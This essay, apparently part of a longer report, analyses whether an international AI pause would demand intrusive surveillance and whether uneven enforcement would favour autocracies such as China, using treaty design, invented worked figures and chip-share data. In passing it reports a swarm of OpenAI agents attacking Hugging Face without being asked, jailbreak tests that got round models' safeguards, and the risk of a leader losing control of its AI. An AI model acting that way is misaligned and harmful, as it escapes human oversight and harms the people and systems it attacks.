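The price calculation assumes that chips keep improving during the AI ban. The ban on chip research that Scher and colleagues propose would slow the decline in prices, but it only partly answers the objection because governments would have to enforce that ban too.

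Barnett also fears that the damage would outlast the pause. He points out that people in eastern Germany still vote for socialist politicians more often than people in the west, decades after reunification. That is a weak analogy for surveillance, since voting for socialists is not a sign of repression. A 2021 study by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch is better evidence for his claim. They found that, long after reunification, people trusted others less in the parts of East Germany where the secret police had employed more informers. The secret police themselves, though, were gone by the end of 1990.

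Supporters of regulation reply mainly by pointing to past treaties. David Manheim argued that most treaties do some good and that none so far has led to global tyranny, citing the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, as Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reports. Others have since made the same point about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and added that large data centres are no harder to control. A critic also objected that Belrose was attacking a temporary pause by some countries, when its supporters wanted a step towards international regulation. She replied that she did not see the difference.

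The nuclear comparison is a good guide to the first years of an AI treaty, when dangerous projects still need buildings full of chips. It becomes a poor guide once they need much less hardware, because nobody can download enriched uranium, and a country can control it without watching its citizens' computers. Barnett was writing mainly about a pause that lasts for decades, so he and his critics could both be right.

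Alexander calls it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail when governments don't sign them or the treaties don't work. He expects ordinary people to withdraw their support once a ban interferes with their laptops or gaming computers. His argument is persuasive about a single world government but less reassuring about individual countries, where rulers may not need public support and a treaty can fail at its main purpose yet still leave repressive laws behind. Alexander also doubts that a lasting ban always needs a police state, and gives the example of California, which has blocked most new housing without one. Housing restrictions are easier to enforce, though, because a house is hard to build secretly.

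The length of a pause matters more in more recent versions of the argument. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including the risk that tight global enforcement might eventually produce a totalitarian system. Weak enforcement is also dangerous, he argues, because AI development might then continue only in secret projects and in the least cooperative states. He doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is. In his models, the best choice is often a short pause of months or a few years, starting once developers can build the dangerous system. Governments could enforce such a pause mostly through data centres, without the preventive policing he described in 2019.

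Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, is more favourable to restraint but reaches a similar view. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be much scarier than the surveillance needed to control chips. He thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts it could do so for decades. He adds that unrestrained AI development also risks concentrating power in a few companies or governments, so rejecting a treaty would not remove the danger of tyranny.

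### What governments would do anyway

China built its internet filter, identity checks and camera networks without any AI treaty, and other governments are building similar systems. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies had supplied the technology to 63 countries, but American companies had also supplied it to 32, and about half of the advanced democracies in his survey were using it. A treaty's added effect would be only the surveillance that goes beyond what governments are already doing.

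In China, a treaty duty would matter little as a legal excuse for surveillance, because the Party rarely needs one. The Party might benefit more from softer foreign criticism. If the United States had asked China to find every illegal AI agent, American diplomats would be in a weak position to object to the methods. Chinese officials have used this kind of argument before, replying to Western criticism of the demands on technology companies in China's 2015 counter-terrorism law by saying that Western countries made similar demands.

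Help with equipment and training would probably make the most difference in poorer autocracies and weak democracies that want more surveillance but lack the money or skills. Such a state might receive foreign aid in the form of a system for finding illegal AI agents, then use it to find anonymous critics. It could already buy much of this equipment and training from China, so the treaty's added effect would depend on how much cheaper or more respectable it made them.

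The legal duty itself could have its largest effect in democracies, where officials usually need a law before they can watch people and judges ask why the law is necessary. A European government that wanted to retain everyone's connection records could argue that an international treaty had recognised autonomous AI as a threat to national security. Courts would not have to accept this argument. In 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice upheld a 2016 EU law on airline passenger records but limited it to what was strictly necessary against terrorism and serious crime. People in democracies would therefore have more to lose from a badly written treaty, although they would also be better able to resist it.

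### Terms that could limit the effect

Negotiators could write limits into the treaty from the beginning. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates. Whether such terms worked would depend largely on who could enforce them.

| Treaty term | What it could prevent | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that cover only chip factories and data centres | Claims that the treaty requires home searches | Little enforcement needed | Leaves private agents out |
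| Limits on how officials may use inspection data | Police use of the data against critics | Courts, privacy regulators | Autocracies have few independent ones |
| Rights clause | Foreign help in prosecuting dissidents | The state asked to help, by refusing | Protects few people from their own government |
| Expiry dates for surveillance powers | Powers that outlast the danger | Legislatures | They often renew the powers |
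| Limits on foreign aid | Treaty money paying for phone monitoring | Donors | The state can buy equipment elsewhere |

Rights clauses are worth having, and some governments oppose them. In August 2024 Iran tried to remove a sentence from the cybercrime convention saying that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. States rejected the attempt by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Diario Libre stresses that the convention also requires oversight of police powers, clear limits and access to remedies. But the convention leaves much of the detail to each country's own law, and all three states that have ratified it have opted out of the provision that lets another state take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

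An AI treaty could forbid such opt-outs, although China and some other states might then refuse to join. Its members could also stop supplying chips to a government that abused its powers. The Nicaraguan case suggests that they would hesitate to punish a country that was otherwise complying with the treaty, especially if that country was China. Equipment might protect data on AI chips better than promises would. If the devices that Baker and colleagues describe reported only whether a data centre had followed the rules, officials could not use them to obtain customer conversations.

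Expiry dates have a mixed record. The Patriot Act set several of its surveillance powers to end in 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended its original 25-year term indefinitely in 1995. A ban on dangerous AI may also need to last indefinitely, so negotiators could make only its intrusive powers expire. Each legislature would then have to vote to renew them, after an independent report on how many violators officials had caught and how many innocent people they had searched. In an autocracy the vote would be a formality, but the treaty could require the government to publish the report.

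Limiting the treaty's duties to industrial sites avoids most of these problems, because a government could not plausibly claim that a treaty about data centres required it to search homes. It could still search for private AI agents under its own laws, but it would have to defend those searches as its own choice.

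## Whether unequal enforcement would shift power toward autocracies

Even a treaty confined to chips and data centres would be harder for some states to enforce than for others, and critics fear that autocracies would gain power as a result. But this difference in enforcement would probably be one of the ban's smaller effects.

### Five terms

Compared with an unrestricted race, a state's net gain or loss from joining the ban is roughly

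N = T − C + L + E − R

- T is the value of the tool AI that it may still use.
- C is the cost of domestic enforcement, including lost liberty and political support as well as money.
- L is whatever the state can use from the illegal work that people and companies do despite the ban.
- E is the expected value of a covert project, after allowing for the chance of discovery and the penalties. A state that expects to lose by cheating won't cheat, so E is then zero.
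- R is the position that the state would have reached in a race, and gave up by stopping.

The first four terms together give the state's position under the ban. If the autocracy's N minus the democracy's N is positive, the ban has shifted relative power toward the autocracy. The autocracy's enforcement advantage lowers its C, but it also lowers its L, because a state that suppresses private work has less of that work to use.

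In the example below, all the numbers are invented and the scale is arbitrary. The democracy leads in AI when the treaty begins.

| Term | Democracy | Autocracy | Effect on the autocracy's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI kept (T) | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Cost of enforcement (C) | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Usable illegal work (L) | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Covert project (E) | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Position under the ban | 30 | 27.5 | −2.5 |
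| Position given up (R) | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Net change (N) | −30 | −12.5 | +17.5 |

The ban shifts 17.5 points toward the autocracy, mainly because the democracy gives up a 20-point lead in the race. Cheaper policing contributes only 2 points, and the difference in illegal work offsets most of that.

The direction of the shift depends on how the race would have gone without a ban. If the two countries had been heading for 50 points each, the ban would have shifted 2.5 points toward the democracy. If the autocracy had been heading for a 20-point win, it would have shifted 22.5 points toward the democracy. People who disagree about whether a ban helps autocracies may therefore be disagreeing about who would win without one.

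The burden of enforcement could still decide which country was ahead, because the two are nearly level under the ban. If that burden rose from 3 points to 9 for the democracy, it would trail by 3.5 points instead of leading by 2.5. Enforcement would have to be very burdensome to have that effect, though. Suppose that policing the ban cost the United States $10 billion a year, another invented figure. That is about 1.5% of the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026, according to the congressional testimony of Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Frequent searches of private homes could be a far greater burden, because they would restrict liberty and anger the public.

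The table understates the danger of the covert project. It values the project at 4 points, based on a 10% chance of gaining 40. If the ban stopped all the autocracy's legal competitors and this raised its chance of success to 60%, the project would be worth 24 points and the autocracy would be 17.5 points ahead under the ban.

Both countries lose in this example because the table leaves out the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. Suppose each government counts the destruction of both countries as −100 points and thinks the ban would remove the danger entirely. The autocracy would then prefer the ban if it thought a race had more than about a 9% chance of destroying both countries. The democracy has more to give up, so its threshold would be about 19%.

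### When weak policing leaves more capability

A democracy that enforced the ban badly would have more illegal agents and private laboratories on its territory. This would weaken the ban but might slightly increase the democracy's power. If the treaty collapsed, its government could seize a working model, recruit the engineers who built it or take over their laboratory. An autocracy that had eliminated all private work would have only state projects to draw on.

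States sometimes use people they should be arresting. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing criminal hackers who had broken into at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already among the FBI's most wanted cyber criminals, and according to the indictment, the officers used him instead of detaining him.

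This case suggests that an authoritarian state with a capable police force can choose which offenders to leave alone. A democracy that used an illegal laboratory's work would run a greater risk of a judge or journalist finding out. It might therefore have more illegal capability on its territory than an autocracy but be less able to use it.

The amount of hardware involved would be small by national standards. If police missed 1,000 clusters of 16 H100s each, those 16,000 chips would have about 1% of the computing power that China could hide under Plan A, according to the AI Futures Project's median estimate. They would also be scattered and hard to use together. New methods would be more valuable than the chips, because researchers can develop many of them on a few chips, and a government could then run them on a much larger cluster.

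Distrust is a more serious danger. A rival that mistook weak policing for cheating might start a covert project as insurance, or leave the treaty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that weak policing raised the yearly chance of the treaty collapsing from 5% to 10%. Its chance of lasting ten years would fall from 60% to 35%.

If the ban collapsed, the state that could resume development fastest would benefit most. That might well be the democracy if it had more chips and engineers, but a rival that had been cheating would have a head start. Weak enforcement may therefore bring back the race, with each side more suspicious than before, without necessarily shifting power to an autocracy.

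### Who is ahead

The best available figures suggest that the United States would give up more than China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

The gap in new chips may be even wider. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of AI computing power equals 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But China has other suppliers. Chan reports that the chipmaker Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 750,000 of its newest model, and that Chinese factories hoped to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

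Chinese companies also use chips outside China. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. National shares may therefore understate what Chinese developers can use today. Those developers could lose much of this access under a treaty that put foreign data centres on a register.

China trails by much less in model quality than in computing power. Chan put it "several months or more" behind in April 2026, and Anthropic gave a similar estimate in May. The LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* guesses about eight months. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers, partly explains why the gap in quality is smaller. Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only so far. He also credits Chinese laboratories with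 real innovations, especially in getting more from limited hardware.

If American companies stopped building better models, Chinese companies would lose a cheap way to improve their own through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A country that learns partly by copying may therefore gain less from continuing alone than its recent progress suggests. But it would also have time to catch up in whatever the ban still allowed.

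That time could matter a great deal in chipmaking. Chan argues that American export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build almost the entire supply chain at home. As a hypothetical example, if the ban let both countries keep buying chips for tool AI, and China's stock grew by 50% a year while the American stock grew by 20%, China would erase a fivefold American lead in about seven years. If the treaty then ended, the two countries would restart the race from roughly equal positions. A ban on research into better chips would slow this down, but China could still build more factories for the chips it can already make.

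### What Washington and Beijing want from AI

Another reason China might give up less than the United States is that its leaders seem to have different goals for AI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI that improves manufacturing, medicine, education and government services, rather than AGI. A national programme called "AI Plus" promotes these uses. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but Chan says Chinese industry as a whole focuses more on making models cheap, getting people to use them and connecting them to machines.

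Much of this could continue under a ban. A model that detects faults on an assembly line is a tool, and a self-driving lorry would probably count as one too. If countries could no longer compete to build the most capable model, they would compete to use permitted ones, and China's factories would help it do so. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan acknowledges that American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but thinks they may struggle to manufacture at China's scale.

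This could reverse one line of the worked example. If the autocracy got 30 points from tool AI and the democracy 24, the autocracy would be 9.5 points ahead under the ban, with the other figures unchanged. On current evidence, larger gains from tool AI are a more plausible route to Chinese advantage than easier enforcement.

Beijing may not act on its stated aims, though. The guidelines that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 promote agents, which a ban on autonomy would restrict. Chan also notes that the country's military and security services have long sought better AI for defence and attack. Anthropic reports that the military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Even if Beijing wants AI mainly for its economy, it may be unwilling to give up autonomous weapons.

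American leaders talk more openly about winning. In September 2026, Donald Trump opposed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, described a proposal for slower development as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Both Trump and the newspaper treat restraint as a question of who leads. This makes it hard to negotiate, because two countries cannot both gain relative to each other.

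### Surveillance AI that would stay legal

Some tool AI is especially valuable to autocrats because it helps them stay in power. One example is facial recognition, which a ban on autonomous AI would not cover because the software does a bounded task and an officer normally decides what to do with the result.

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman measured the effects of facial recognition in China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the three months after unrest in their area.

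It was harder to tell whether the cameras worked, because places that buy more equipment may differ from other places in many ways. The economists therefore used the weather, because people are more likely to protest on pleasant days and the weather is unrelated to what the police have bought. Good weather led to fewer protests in areas that had bought more facial recognition than in areas that had bought less.

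The contracts also helped the companies that won them. These firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first contract than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. An autocrat who buys cameras to control protest may therefore also strengthen the domestic industry that makes the AI a ban would still permit.

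In a second study that year, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists examined 1,636 international AI deals with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals, and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. American AI exports didn't show this pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technology.

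The first study gives fairly good evidence that facial recognition discourages protest, although its count of unrest depends on what newspapers could report. It does not show that the technology makes a regime safe, and the protests against zero-Covid in November 2022 came after years of heavy spending on cameras. The export study is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because a government that is already becoming more repressive may seek out the equipment. It also counts deals without measuring their size.

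A ban could nonetheless deny autocrats something more valuable, the ability to repress people without relying on human enforcers. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this need. A system that chose its own suspects, followed them for months and sent drones to arrest them would be autonomous under most definitions, so a ruler who kept the treaty would still need officers willing to obey him. His citizens and most democracies would welcome that limit on his power.

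### A democratic lead first

For people who worry about autocracies, the main alternative to a ban is for democracies to get far enough ahead in AI to set the terms. Anthropic makes this case with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies then have time to write the rules, and Beijing has a reason to cooperate on safety. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster than its rivals adopt theirs, and its military and cyber forces benefit.

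Anthropic also argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, because companies hurry to release models and governments hesitate to regulate them. It says Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions, and cites an American government test in which testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

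Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the measures it recommends. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its two scenarios leave out two important possibilities, that both countries stop and that the leader loses control of its own AI. The scenarios are therefore better arguments against letting China catch up in a race than against a ban that China also obeyed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive has since called for slower progress (Amodei, 2026), both because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

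Under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What*. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is about eight months, democracies cannot take that much time alone without letting China pass them, so they would need either a larger lead or an agreement.

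Amodei wants to widen the lead first, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that doing so over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons, and might eventually add a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because governments could hardly verify it.

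In his second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

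The weakness of this strategy is its timing. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. If he is right, spending three to five years building a lead to secure an agreement would be far too slow. American companies would also have to keep developing the technology he considers dangerous during those years, and every improvement would increase what the United States would have to give up in a later deal.

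A large American lead could also frighten Beijing into acting preemptively. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei treats the lead as if it automatically became military power. A country still has to mine the minerals, build the drones and train the crews, and one that is a few months ahead in models may be behind in several of these.

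### A deal that spreads power

The AI Futures Project thinks that mutual restraint could leave power more evenly spread than a race would. Under its Plan A, as summarized in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway improvement in AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the project's scenario. The two governments use the extra time to make AI safe and distribute its benefits widely.

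More companies and countries would have frontier AI under the plan than in a race, as the project also argues when defending the plan's monitoring. In a race, a company or government that was slightly ahead when AI began to improve itself might leave everyone else far behind. Even if the winner were American, most Americans could be left with little say.

This argument depends on governments carrying out the whole plan. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* objected that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar version that concentrates power among the people running it, and that those people would rationally choose that version. The US and Chinese governments could agree to share control of AI and exclude the public and all other countries. The objection also applies to a ban, because a treaty that left two governments in charge of inspections could weaken smaller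 democracies without shifting any power from the United States to China.

Plan A also gives China much of what it would want, including access to new methods and time to catch up. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, these are the terms Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A simple ban would have less of this problem because it would not require American companies to publish their methods. But the United States would still lose its chance to turn a lead in models into a permanent advantage.

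### Whether China would need a deal

The LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* doubts that China would accept such an intrusive agreement. Under the plan, Beijing signs because it would otherwise fall hopelessly behind. But China already leads the United States in making batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and most metals, and it sees itself as a rising power. Its leaders would have to believe that a lead of several months in AI could outweigh these advantages, and they might not believe it even if it were true.

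The project member who replied largely accepted the point. If China caught up, or did not realise how dangerous a small gap could be, it would have less reason to want a deal. The United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side falling behind usually wants an agreement more than the side in front.

That makes bargaining difficult, because each country would most want a ban when the other least wanted one. Uncertainty about who would win could make agreement easier. In the worked example, the democracy expected to win the race and would have signed only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 19%. If both countries expected to finish with 50 points, the democracy would sign above about 13% and the autocracy above 15%. The more reluctant country would need less persuading than when one side was confident of winning.

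Neither the United States nor China can be confident of winning the AI race on the present evidence. If computing power decides the race, and AI increasingly does its own research, America's advantage could grow quickly. If the race depends on putting good models into the most factories and weapons, China could win despite its shortage of chips. Bauschard adds a third possibility that both governments tend to ignore, in which AI becomes strong enough to override every other source of national power and no government controls it.

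Most other democracies would give up much less under a ban than the United States would. The European Union, with 5% of the world's AI compute, has little prospect of winning a race on its own, although *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership of mid-sized countries could produce frontier models. A ban might also protect these democracies from dependence on either leading AI power. In weighing a ban, they would therefore give more weight than the United States to the burden of enforcement and the risk that a great power would cheat.
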